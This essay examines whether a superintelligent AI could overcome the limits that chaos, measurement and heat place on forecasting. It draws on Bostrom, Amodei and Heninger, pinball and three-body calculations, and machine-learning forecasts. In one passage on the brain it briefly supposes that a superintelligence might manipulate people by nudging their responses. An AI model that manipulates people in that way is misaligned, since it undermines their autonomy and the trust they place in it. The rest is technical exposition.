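# Can greater intelligence overcome unpredictability in complex systems?

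## The claim that advanced AI could remove the great risks

The atmosphere, ecosystems and economies are complex systems, meaning that they have many interacting parts and their overall behaviour is hard to work out from those parts. Forecasts of such systems stop being useful beyond some lead time. Several of the gravest dangers to humanity, including pandemics, climate change and war, develop within these systems. Some authors nevertheless expect that advanced artificial intelligence could end most of these dangers. Whether it could depends partly on why forecasts fail. Some fail because nobody has thought hard enough, and others fail because of features of the world that thinking does not change.

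The hope is that a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field, could remove the great risks. This assumes that the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers or humanity intend. An unaligned superintelligence would itself be an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The great risks include natural ones, such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, which come from processes that would go on without people, and anthropogenic ones, such as nuclear war or an engineered pathogen, which result from human actions.

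### Bostrom's claim and its later forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it is "hard to think of any problem" that a superintelligence could not "solve or at least help us solve". He argued that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. It could also help "reduce or eliminate other existential risks", depending on which technology arrives first. If nanotechnology does, humanity must survive the weapons it makes possible and then the arrival of superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that arrives first and goes well may spare humanity the danger from nanotechnology.

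This claim rests on two abilities, invention and foresight. A superintelligence would do research better than people and would soon have tools that they lack. Bostrom wrote that it would also outperform humans at "understanding which policies would lead to which results" in policy and long-term planning. Unpredictability is a much bigger problem for foresight than for invention. A vaccine protects people even if nobody foresaw when the outbreak would come, but advice on avoiding a war depends on some forecast of what the other side will do.

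Both abilities reappear twenty-three years later in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when people now alive should want superintelligence launched, given that the launch might kill them all. Part of the case for launching is that advanced AI "could remove or reduce many other risks to our survival". An aligned system could counter new bioweapons, help governments avoid wars, and predict the probable results of their largest decisions.

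To reduce risks is less than to eliminate them, and Bostrom has usually joined the two verbs with "or". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) at one point drops "reduce". It argues that an aligned superintelligence would be no danger itself and would be "powerful enough to eliminate all further risks", and it presents this as following from the definition of superintelligence. This does not follow, because the definition compares the machine with the best humans, and a system can beat every human at a task and still do it badly if nobody can do it well. Elsewhere the paper is more careful, saying that protective technologies or settlements in space could "reduce or eliminate" the natural risks, and that superintelligence would probably improve humanity's chances of getting safely past other new technologies.

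To reduce a risk is to lower its probability over some period. To eliminate it is to bring that probability to zero and keep it there. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses, puts all natural existential risk together at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Suppose a superintelligence cut that by 99 per cent, to one in a million per century, and could do no better. Nobody alive would notice the remainder. Over a million centuries, though, the chance of escaping catastrophe would be $(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or about 37 per cent. (Whether the yearly risk could go on falling, so that the total stays small, is a further question.)

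Bostrom's 2026 argument needs only a reduction. Its simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07 per cent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as

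$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

that is, as long as $x$ is below about 97 per cent. People still die in this model, only much more rarely, and the gain comes from rejuvenation medicine. Nothing in the calculation requires anyone to foresee a catastrophe. Bostrom left for later work the analysis that also counts all possible future generations, for whom existential risk is the central concern. There the choice of verb would matter a great deal.

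In Ord's estimates, most existential risk comes from human activity. He puts the chance per century of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects at about 1 in 1,000,000 for an asteroid strike, about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. These are one person's judgements, and Baum (2022) argues that natural catastrophes may be a significantly larger risk than earlier analyses found, because humanity's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But if the ranking is even roughly right, most of what a superintelligence would have to prevent comes from people, who hear forecasts and act on them.

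### What Amodei thinks intelligence cannot buy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is about as hopeful as Bostrom on medicine and much more explicit about what would limit a very capable AI. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks it might make the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five or ten, including reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease.

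Amodei uses an idea from economics to explain why progress would not be faster still. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and in the same way, a world with plenty of intelligence will be limited by something else. The essay lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. Intrinsic complexity bears most directly on forecasting. Even incredibly powerful AI, Amodei writes, "could predict only marginally further ahead in a chaotic system" than today's humans and computers can, at least in the general case. Chaos is behaviour in which tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially, even when the laws contain no randomness. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three masses under one another's gravity. Amodei explains in a footnote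 that because errors compound, an enormous increase in computing power gives only a little more lead time, and measurement errors may reduce that gain.

Amodei extends the idea to economies, though with less confidence. He writes that planning a whole economy centrally may be "a bit like a classical chaotic system", too complex to manage except in a mostly decentralised way. He includes an objection from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argues that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Amodei is less optimistic about peace than about health. Because conflict is adversarial and AI can help either side, he sees no strong reason to expect that AI will favour peace by its nature, which is a serious reservation if the larger risks come from people.

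The sentence about chaotic systems is an argument about computing power, not a measurement. A superintelligence might also build better instruments or find better laws. How much those would improve forecasts depends on how far ahead present forecasts reach and what limits them. Four terms help distinguish the possibilities. The *state* of a system is the full set of quantities that determines how it will develop from a given moment; for three stars, it is their masses, positions and velocities. The *predictability horizon* is the lead time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average, or misses some stated accuracy. The *practical limit* is the horizon reached with today's data, models and computers. The *intrinsic limit* is the horizon that would remain with a perfect model and an arbitrarily small but nonzero error in the starting state.

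Amodei's claim is most likely to hold where the practical limit is already close to the intrinsic one, or where each extra day of forecast requires measuring the starting state many times more accurately. It is least likely to hold where forecasts stop early because nobody has made the relevant measurements or because the model is poor. Researchers have to determine which case applies to each system. Amodei also expects some limits to loosen with time, since an AI that lacks data today can help build the instrument that collects it.

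### Four ways for a forecast to fail

If $x_0$ is a system's current state and $F$ is the law that determines how it changes up to time $t$, its state at time $t$ is $x_t = F(x_0)$. A forecaster knows neither $x_0$ nor $F$ exactly, so they calculate the forecast from an estimated state $\hat{x}_0$ and a model $\hat{F}$.

The calculation may fail because nobody who has the information works out what follows from it. Intelligence directly addresses this failure, which is common outside mathematics too. Amodei points to CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used as a general tool for editing genes.

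The model may also be wrong, so that $\hat{F}$ differs from $F$. This is called *model error*. More intelligence helps if the existing data already support a better law that people have missed. The protein-structure program AlphaFold may be an example, since it did much better than decades of carefully designed physics modelling. More intelligence helps less in particle physics, where theorists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

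A third cause is a poorly known state. The gap between $\hat{x}_0$ and $x_0$ is the *initial-condition error*, and closing it takes observation. A clever forecaster can decide where to look and extract more from each reading, but the information still has to come from the system. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that science rests on many contingent facts, some of which take a long time to observe. Robots could collect such facts faster and on a larger scale than people do. Nielsen expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks this way, but he also expects new ones to appear.

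The outcome may also depend on the forecast. If $f$ is the forecast that people hear, the law becomes $x_t = F(x_0, f)$, and publishing a prediction changes the outcome. In Nielsen's example from the debate on existential risk, a sufficiently strong argument that some technology will destroy humanity would probably lead people to change what they do and avert the disaster, making the forecast false. Greater intelligence does not automatically solve this problem and may enlarge the effect, since people react more strongly to a forecaster they trust. A more intelligent forecaster may be able to search for a prediction that stays true after publication, if one exists. Someone who cares more about preventing the disaster than about being right can also publish a forecast to provoke this reaction.

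Intelligence alone can fix only one of these four failures, the shortage of reasoning. To deal with a wrong model or a poorly known state, it often needs new data as well, and when people respond to the forecast, it has to account for their response.

### A problem with nothing to measure

Mathematics shows what reasoning can do when a problem requires nothing else. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates the problem with nine dots, which give eight such pairs in a line and twelve in a three-by-three grid. Erdős found that a grid with a much finer, carefully chosen spacing does slightly better than the ordinary one, with about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero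 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that this is true even of the best arrangement, which would give $n^{1+o(1)}$ pairs, where $o(1)$ is a term that tends to zero.

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model's proof gives, for infinitely many values of $n$, arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works.

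Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. The model replaced them with a sequence of ever larger number systems. The points of each system form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, which one can think of as many planes combined. The lattice has very many steps whose length is exactly one in every plane. Projecting a piece of the lattice onto a single plane therefore keeps those distances and gives a flat set of points with more unit distances than any grid has.

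No step in this disproof needed an observation of the physical world. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks and simplifies the proof, and traces its crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory, which is also a product of reasoning. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, told Scientific American that the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves had they spent as much time looking for one. Most had believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture, so for eighty years the problem had lacked thought in the right direction. A second AI system, built on Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro and cut off from the internet, later arrived at the same central construction over 15 rounds of exploration (*Stellar Colosseum*, 2026).

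A computer cannot predict where three stars will be in a million years without their current positions and velocities, however precisely it applies the law of gravity. Suppose astronomers measure these to ten decimal places. Countless different starting states match those measurements, and if the motion is chaotic, they can lead to quite different arrangements of the stars. A superintelligence could prove this, work out which arrangements are more probable, and design a telescope to measure the eleventh digit, but it could not deduce that digit from the first ten. How much further ahead it could predict with the eleventh digit depends on how fast the error grows.

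## How chaos turns a small error into a time limit

An error in a chaotic system grows like a debt at compound interest, multiplying by the same factor over every equal stretch of time. If the error in the starting state is $\delta$, then after a time $t$ it is roughly

$$\delta(t) = \delta\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average exponential rate at which a small error grows. Its inverse, $1/\lambda$, is the *Lyapunov time*, the time it takes the error to grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a chaotic system as one whose largest Lyapunov exponent is positive and whose motion stays within bounds. A pendulum that friction brings to rest has only negative exponents, so errors in its starting position shrink over time.

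Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of $\Delta$. The forecast stops being useful at the time $T$ when $\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Solving for $T$ gives the predictability horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

If the forecaster measures the starting state ten times more accurately, $\delta$ becomes $\delta/10$ and the horizon grows by $\ln 10/\lambda$, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times. The next tenfold improvement adds the same amount, although it is usually harder to achieve. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes these gains as "logarithmic returns".

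Even though the prediction horizon grows only logarithmically with measurement precision, the gain can be large in a slow system. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) gives the Lyapunov time of the solar system as about 5 million years. Measuring the planets ten times more precisely would therefore extend the horizon by more than 11 million years, and chaos does not prevent us from predicting the next century's eclipses.

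The formula also holds for laws a computer has learned from data. *Certified World Models* (2026) trained a model on the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos, and measured how long starting errors of different sizes took to reach a fixed threshold. In three training runs, this horizon rose almost exactly linearly with $\ln(1/\delta)$. The slopes implied Lyapunov exponents within 1.2, 1.4 and 7.9 per cent of the known value, 0.906.

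However, the exponent is only an average growth rate. Khovanov showed in *What is non-hyperbolicity, that we should be mindful of it?* (2026) that two calculated solutions of the Lorenz system stay together for a while, then separate abruptly when they pass a region where the flow divides. The growth rate can also depend on the size of the error. In the atmosphere, for example, small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones.

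Amodei's argument that a huge increase in computing power adds little lead time needs qualifying for systems with few variables, where calculating with extra digits is easier than measuring them. Khovanov notes that the number of digits a calculation needs grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast, and Boekholt's group worked with about 300 decimal places. But no instrument can measure the position of a star to 300 places, and each further digit requires an instrument ten times more precise.

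### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that moves without friction on a flat table and bounces between three round discs arranged in a triangle. The player wants to keep the ball between the discs as long as possible. Each disc has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between any two discs is 5 cm.

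Let $b$ be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disc. The ball strikes the disc at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$, and leaves at the same angle on the other side. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance $db_0$ from the first. It strikes at an angle that differs by $d\theta = db_0/(R\cos\theta)$, so its direction after the bounce differs by $2\,d\theta$. The balls then travel at least a distance $L$ to the next disc, by which time their paths are at least $2L\,d\theta$ apart. Since $\cos\theta$ is never greater than 1,

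$$db_1 \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 = 5\,db_0.$$

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, and $N$ bounces multiply it by at least $5^N$. Measured per bounce instead of per second, the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. An error of $10^{-10}$ m, about the diameter of an atom, grows by a factor of 244 million in 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit the centre of a disc while the other missed the disc.

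Putting other starting errors into the formula shows how little precision buys:

| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| $10^{-10}$ m (an atom) | 11.9 |
| $10^{-13}$ m | 16.2 |
| $10^{-17}$ m | 21.9 |

Measuring the ball's position to a thousandth of an atom's width would add $\ln 1000/\ln 5$, or about 4.3 bounces. These estimates are on the high side, because the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce and the calculation ignores any error in the ball's velocity.

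### Does a limit on prediction limit skill?

Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can predict the ball's path between the discs for more than 12 bounces. A superintelligence might beat people at predicting the eighth bounce, by designing sharper cameras or machining the ball and discs more precisely, but it would soon reach the same limit. Heninger and Johnson argue more generally that a superintelligence would have little room to improve on people at tasks they already do almost perfectly, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or at tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. They put long-range prediction of chaotic systems in the second group.

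This is sound as a claim about prediction. Heninger's further claim, that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, is much weaker, and his own account of professional pinball counts against it. Good players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores many points, and wait for the ramp to return it. They mostly keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Heninger rightly takes this as evidence that chaos is worth avoiding. But the players' scores do not depend on predicting a thirteenth bounce, so the limit on prediction does not obviously limit their scores.

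Whether the limit on prediction matters depends on the player's goal. Suppose one button starts an unpredictable machine and another reliably gives a prize. The best player presses the second button every time, without needing to understand the machine. If the pinball limit were 120 bounces instead of 12, good play on a real table would not change. A player who can touch the ball during the game may also be able to steer it without a long forecast.

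Even when no one can predict very far ahead, one person can have a large advantage over others. Suppose two traders bet against each other on the tenth bounce, and only one of them can measure the ball finely enough to predict it. That trader will win nearly every time, even though neither could predict the thirtieth bounce.

Heninger and Johnson also apply their argument to the human brain. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If the brain amplifies atomic-scale disturbances into different decisions, some human behaviour would be unpredictable to any intelligence, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the brain does this. Even if it does, the pinball objection applies here too, because a manipulator may only need to make some response more likely, not predict a person's exact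 words.

Anyone arguing that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do about some danger therefore has to show both that the system amplifies errors quickly and that averting the danger requires a prediction that chaos rules out.

### Heat and quantum uncertainty

If $\lambda$ stays the same for errors of every size, the horizon formula has no maximum, because a small enough $\delta$ gives a horizon of any length. A hard limit exists only if something in nature stops the error from shrinking below some size.

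Heninger puts this floor at the diameter of an atom and attributes it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more sharply defined position makes the velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a pinball, the quantum floor is actually far lower. The principle requires

$$\Delta x\,\Delta v \ge \frac{\hbar}{2m},$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta v$ are the uncertainties in position and velocity, $m$ is the mass, and $\hbar$ is about $10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. A steel pinball weighs about 80 grams. At one metre per second, it crosses the 5 cm gap in a twentieth of a second. The best compromise between the two uncertainties then leaves the ball's position at the next disc uncertain by roughly $10^{-17}$ m, which is ten million times smaller than an atom. That allows about 22 bounces.

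Heat limits prediction before quantum uncertainty does. At room temperature, random thermal motion gives a free 80-gram ball an unpredictable velocity of about $2\times10^{-10}$ metres per second in each direction. By the next disc, the ball has drifted by about $10^{-11}$ m, so its path can be predicted for about 13 bounces. Cooling the ball to three degrees above absolute zero would cut the drift tenfold and add 1.4 bounces. Heninger's limit is therefore roughly right for a ball at room temperature, but because of heat rather than quantum uncertainty. His estimate of the minimum quantum uncertainty is too high by a factor of ten million, though correcting it adds only ten bounces to the quantum limit.

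A full quantum calculation would not extend the forecast. As Heninger explains, quantum mechanics describes the ball as a wave packet, whose width grows at the same rate as the classical error. Once the packet has spread across the table, the theory gives only the probabilities of finding the ball in different places.

Thermal motion also keeps disturbing a system after the forecast begins, so even perfect knowledge of the starting state allows prediction only for a limited time. Khovanov demonstrated this by running 1,000 simulations of the Lorenz system from exactly the same state, each with different weak random noise. He also ran 1,000 simulations without added noise that differed only in their numerical method. These looked the same until about time 12.7, or some 11 Lyapunov times, while the noisy simulations spread apart about six time units earlier. A better starting measurement could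 not have recovered those six units, though reducing the noise could. In simulations of the same system by Durstewitz and colleagues, 10 per cent noise made prediction hopeless beyond one Lyapunov time.

### Three black holes and the Planck length

Three bodies moving under their own gravity can be modelled without friction or random noise, so they allow a cleaner test of how much precision it can take to predict a chaotic system. Boekholt and colleagues simulated 1,212 sets of three equal masses, each set released from rest in a different arrangement. Usually, one body eventually escapes and leaves the other two orbiting each other. When that happened, the researchers reversed all the velocities and ran the simulation again for the same length of time. Newton's laws work the same forwards and backwards in time, so an exact calculation would return the bodies to where they started. If they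 did not return, numerical errors had grown as large as the system.

At roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the triples failed to return. The researchers then repeated the failures with smaller and smaller errors, down to about one part in $10^{70}$. The share that failed, $f$, fell very slowly with the permitted error $\varepsilon$:

$$f \propto \varepsilon^{0.029}.$$

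Each tenfold gain in accuracy fixed only 6 or 7 per cent of the triples that were still failing, because triples differ in how much they amplify an error before they break up. Some multiply it by a thousand and others by more than $10^{70}$.

The team applied this result to three black holes, each of a million solar masses, about a parsec (3.3 light years, or about $10^{51}$ Planck lengths) apart. The Planck length, around $10^{-35}$ m, is the scale at which physicists expect existing theories of space and gravity to fail, so a position specified more finely may have no physical meaning. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-51}$, the fitted curve implies that up to 5 per cent of triples are unpredictable.

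These triples had no overall rotation. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2025) simulated 12 groups of 2,048 triples with different amounts of rotation and increased the accuracy to one part in $10^{90}$. The share of unpredictable triples rose from about 5 per cent without rotation to about 30 per cent in the group with the most rotation. They had expected rotation to reduce the chaos, because rotating bodies have fewer close encounters. But rotating triples last longer, which gives errors more time to grow, and errors in long-lived triples can also grow faster.

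Smaller triples are closer in size to the Planck length, so they need less amplification. In the group with the most rotation, the share was 37 per cent for asteroids and 49 per cent for grains of dust. These figures apply to triples that are unstable or nearly so. A triple in which two bodies orbit closely and the third stays far away, like the Earth and Moon with the Sun, amplifies errors much more slowly. The calculations also leave out gravitational waves, which make black holes above about ten million solar masses merge before the errors have grown that far. The Planck length is an assumed lower limit, since no experiment has tested physics at that scale.

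A real triple would become unpredictable for a more ordinary reason, the gravity of other stars. Galaxies contain billions of stars, and Boekholt and Portegies Zwart estimated that a single one a thousand parsecs away shifts the black holes' orbits by about 30 metres. Without exact knowledge of that star, a forecaster would fail to predict 49 to 77 per cent of the triples, depending on their rotation.

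Some arrangements of three bodies are less sensitive. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes simulations that found a mixture of regular and chaotic regions even among starting positions less than a Planck length apart. In a regular region, a tiny shift in the starting position leaves the outcome unchanged. A superintelligence could therefore predict some triples for their whole lifetimes and identify the others by running the same reversal test.

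### What machine learning has gained

In 2018, a machine-learning result appeared to extend the time limit. Edward Ott, Jaideep Pathak and colleagues at the University of Maryland forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a flickering flame front, for about eight Lyapunov times. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning’s ‘Amazing’ Ability to Predict Chaos*, this was roughly eight times further ahead than earlier methods. Their program did not use the equation, only a record of how its solution had developed.

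The method, reservoir computing, feeds measurements into a fixed network of randomly connected artificial neurons. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the neurons' signals into an output, until the output matches the next measurement. To forecast further ahead, the program uses each output as the next input. Because each point on a flame front affects only its neighbours, the Maryland group divided a long front into overlapping stretches and gave each one its own network. Combining the networks with a conventional physical model later extended the forecast to 12 Lyapunov times.

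Neither result breaks the horizon formula. A learned model adds an error of its own at every step. If each step multiplies the existing error by $G$ and adds a new error $\varepsilon$, then the horizon is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta + c\,\varepsilon}{\delta + c\,\varepsilon}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{G-1}.$$

*Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) analyses horizons in this way. When the starting error is negligible, a poorly trained model has a horizon close to zero, while the smallest training errors considered, about $10^{-7}$, give a horizon of around ten Lyapunov times. Better learning reduces $\varepsilon$, but once $c\,\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\delta$, the original formula applies again and further learning barely extends the horizon.

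Better learning could still have extended the Maryland forecasts. They lasted eight Lyapunov times, during which an error grows by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000, so their effective starting error was about a three-thousandth of the tolerated error. A computer with the exact equation and a starting state correct to 16 digits could in principle forecast for about 35 Lyapunov times before the error reached 10 per cent. For simulated data with almost no starting error, the exact equation would therefore have allowed a considerably longer forecast, although the chaos theorist Holger Kantz told Quanta Magazine that the technique was "almost as good as knowing the truth".

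More recently, Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested whether Chronos, a general forecasting model whose training data included no chaotic systems, could predict them. They gave it 512 points from each of 135 such systems and had it predict what came next. In one example from the Lorenz system, its forecast stayed close to the true path for more than three Lyapunov times, though a different starting point could make it much worse. Across all the systems, the larger versions of Chronos did better than all but one of the specially trained models they were compared with.

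Much of Chronos's apparent insight into the dynamics is copying. It tends to find a stretch of the record that resembles the present and repeat what followed. *Context parroting* (2025) shows that a simple program that does only this outperforms pretrained forecasting models on chaotic systems.

In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a model that comes closer to learning how chaotic systems behave in general. They started with 129 known systems, altered and combined them, and kept the chaotic results until they had about 20,000. The model trained only on these, yet it outperformed general forecasting models on 9,300 systems that were not in its training data, and on recordings of a real double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits. It could even forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation without training on any equation of that type. When the total amount of training data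 was held constant, the model's errors fell as the number of different systems rose.

Panda still cannot follow a chaotic system's exact path indefinitely. Lai and colleagues, who built it, write that the error must diverge at any finite precision, and at long range their forecasts drift towards the average. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026), Panda forecast a simulated food chain accurately for several cycles and then failed. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) introduced DynaMix, which uses a short record of an unfamiliar system to reproduce how it behaves on average over long periods, though not its exact path.

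A forecast horizon measured in Lyapunov times depends on the starting error, the tolerated error and how the forecast is tested. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) states that chaotic systems typically become unpredictable after three to five Lyapunov times. By the formula, this is true when the starting error is between about 1/20 and 1/150 of the tolerated error, and a better measurement gives a longer horizon. Researchers usually test a forecast against a single noise-free simulation. When Khovanov instead compared a reservoir computer's forecasts with 1,000 noisy versions of the same system, the average horizon was shorter, though he has tried this on only two systems and one kind of network. Durstewitz and colleagues advise great care with any claim to forecast a noisy chaotic system beyond one Lyapunov time.

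How much a more intelligent forecaster could gain therefore depends on whether anyone already knows the laws. An ecologist with good records of several species but no reliable equations may gain a great deal from a model like Panda, because most of the forecast error comes from not knowing how the species interact. An astronomer already knows the law of gravity but can still gain speed. The neural network in *Newton versus the machine* (Breen et al., 2020) solved three-body problems over a limited period up to 100 million times faster than a conventional high-precision program. With that speed, an astronomer can test many more possible starting states, but this does not show which one is true.

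## States that cannot be measured well enough

A model calculates a later state from an earlier one, so even a perfect model is of little use without a starting state. Suppose an engineer understands every gear of a clock inside a sealed box. She can calculate how far its hands will move in the next three hours, but not what time they will show, unless she knows where they are now. The clock is perfectly regular, so her difficulty comes from the unknown starting position, not from chaos.

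For a chaotic system, a forecaster needs that number very precisely, and usually needs many others too. Nobody can measure them all directly, so forecasters measure what they can and try to work out the rest.

### What a record can reveal

A system is *observable* if its laws and a record of what was measured are enough to work out the quantities that were not. The reading at time $t$ is $y_t = h(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state and $h$ gives the reading that each state produces. The system is observable if no two starting states produce the same series of readings.

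Someone who logs a train's position every second can work out its speed, but logging only its speed will never reveal its position, because a train ten kilometres further down the line could give the same readings. A similar problem occurs in the Lorenz system, whose equations stay the same if the signs of its first two variables, $x$ and $y$, are both reversed. A state and its mirror image therefore produce identical records of the third variable, $z$. A forecaster who measures only $z$ cannot tell the two states apart, however long they measure it and however intelligent they are. Measuring $x$ as well distinguishes them immediately.

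Even in an observable system, calculating a hidden quantity from measurements can amplify their errors. If each reading of a train's position may be wrong by a metre, two readings a second apart give a speed that may be wrong by 2 metres per second. If the readings are a tenth of a second apart, the speed may be wrong by 20 metres per second. For a train at constant speed, waiting longer between readings reduces this error. In a chaotic system, the hidden quantity changes between readings, so waiting longer introduces other errors.

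### One cycle of data assimilation

Forecasters usually estimate the present state by combining the latest readings with their previous forecast, which carries information from all the earlier readings. This is called *data assimilation*.

Take a single variable, the temperature at one place, and suppose that the model is exact but that any error in the starting temperature doubles in a day. Yesterday's estimate had a typical error of 1 °C. The model forecasts 20 °C for today, with a typical error that has grown to 2 °C. A thermometer with a typical error of 1 °C then reads 23 °C. The forecaster moves the forecast part of the way towards the reading:

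$$\text{estimate} = \text{forecast} + K\,(\text{reading} - \text{forecast}), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_o^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ are the typical errors of the forecast and the thermometer, so $K = 4/(4+1) = 0.8$. The new estimate is $20 + 0.8\times 3 = 22.4$ °C. Its typical error is $\sqrt{(1-K)\,\sigma_f^2}$, or about 0.89 °C, which is smaller than the error of either the forecast or the thermometer. The next cycle starts from 22.4 °C, and the error doubles again before the next reading.

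If the forecaster repeats this every day, the error after each correction settles at

$$\sigma_o\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{a^2}},$$

where $a$ is the factor by which errors grow between readings. For $a=2$ this is 0.87 °C. A century of further readings would not lower it, because whatever error remained in the old ones has been doubling ever since. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, no other way of processing the same readings does better, so a superintelligence would be stuck at 0.87 °C too. It could, however, read the thermometer every hour. Errors would then grow by only 3 per cent between readings, and the estimate's error would settle at 0.24 °C, which would extend the forecast by almost two days.

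When a model has many variables, the same procedure also corrects those that no instrument measures. If the model's errors in pressure and wind are correlated, a pressure reading also improves the wind estimate.

### Reconstructing a hidden state from the past

Data assimilation needs a model. A stronger argument for intelligence is a theorem that the mathematician Floris Takens published in 1981, which shows that a record of one variable can sometimes replace both the model and the missing measurements.

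Suppose someone measures a single quantity $u$ at regular intervals. They group each reading with the ones before it:

$$(u_t,\; u_{t-1},\; u_{t-2},\; \ldots,\; u_{t-k+1}).$$

Takens showed that if $k$ is large enough, each such list corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. The hidden variables all eventually influence $u$, so the history of $u$ contains information about them. According to *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, the list never needs more than $2d+1$ readings, where $d$ is the dimension of the system. The Lorenz system has three variables, so seven successive values of $x$ are enough.

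The theorem has conditions. The system must follow fixed laws without random disturbances, and the readings must be free of error. As *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* (2018) explains, the system must also have settled onto an *attractor*, the set of states among which it keeps moving, and the measured quantity must not be a badly chosen one. (The Lorenz system's $z$ is a bad choice, because of the mirror images.)

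A forecaster can then do without equations by searching the record for the past state most like the present one and predicting that what followed it will happen again. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz called this the method of analogues, and ecologists have used related methods on plankton and fish. The simple copying program in *Context parroting* also uses the method of analogues.

Tides are the best-known success of prediction from past records. *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) recounts that Laplace had found the equations for tides, but nobody could solve them for real coastlines. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead described the water level at each port as a sum of 10 or 20 regular oscillations. They took the frequencies from astronomy and the sizes from past records, and built a machine of gears and pulleys to add the oscillations together.

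Most systems are less obliging, because good matches are too rare. If each variable ranges over a distance $L$ and the forecaster wants a past state within $\epsilon$ of the present one, the number of recorded states required grows as

$$M \sim \left(\frac{L}{\epsilon}\right)^{D},$$

where $D$ is the dimension of the attractor, roughly the number of variables that are still active. For a match within 1 per cent, each additional active variable makes the necessary record 100 times longer. Cecconi's group tested this on two versions of a simplified atmosphere. In the version with about 3.1 active variables, a hundred recorded states were enough to find a match within 1 per cent. In the version with 6.6, ten million were too few.

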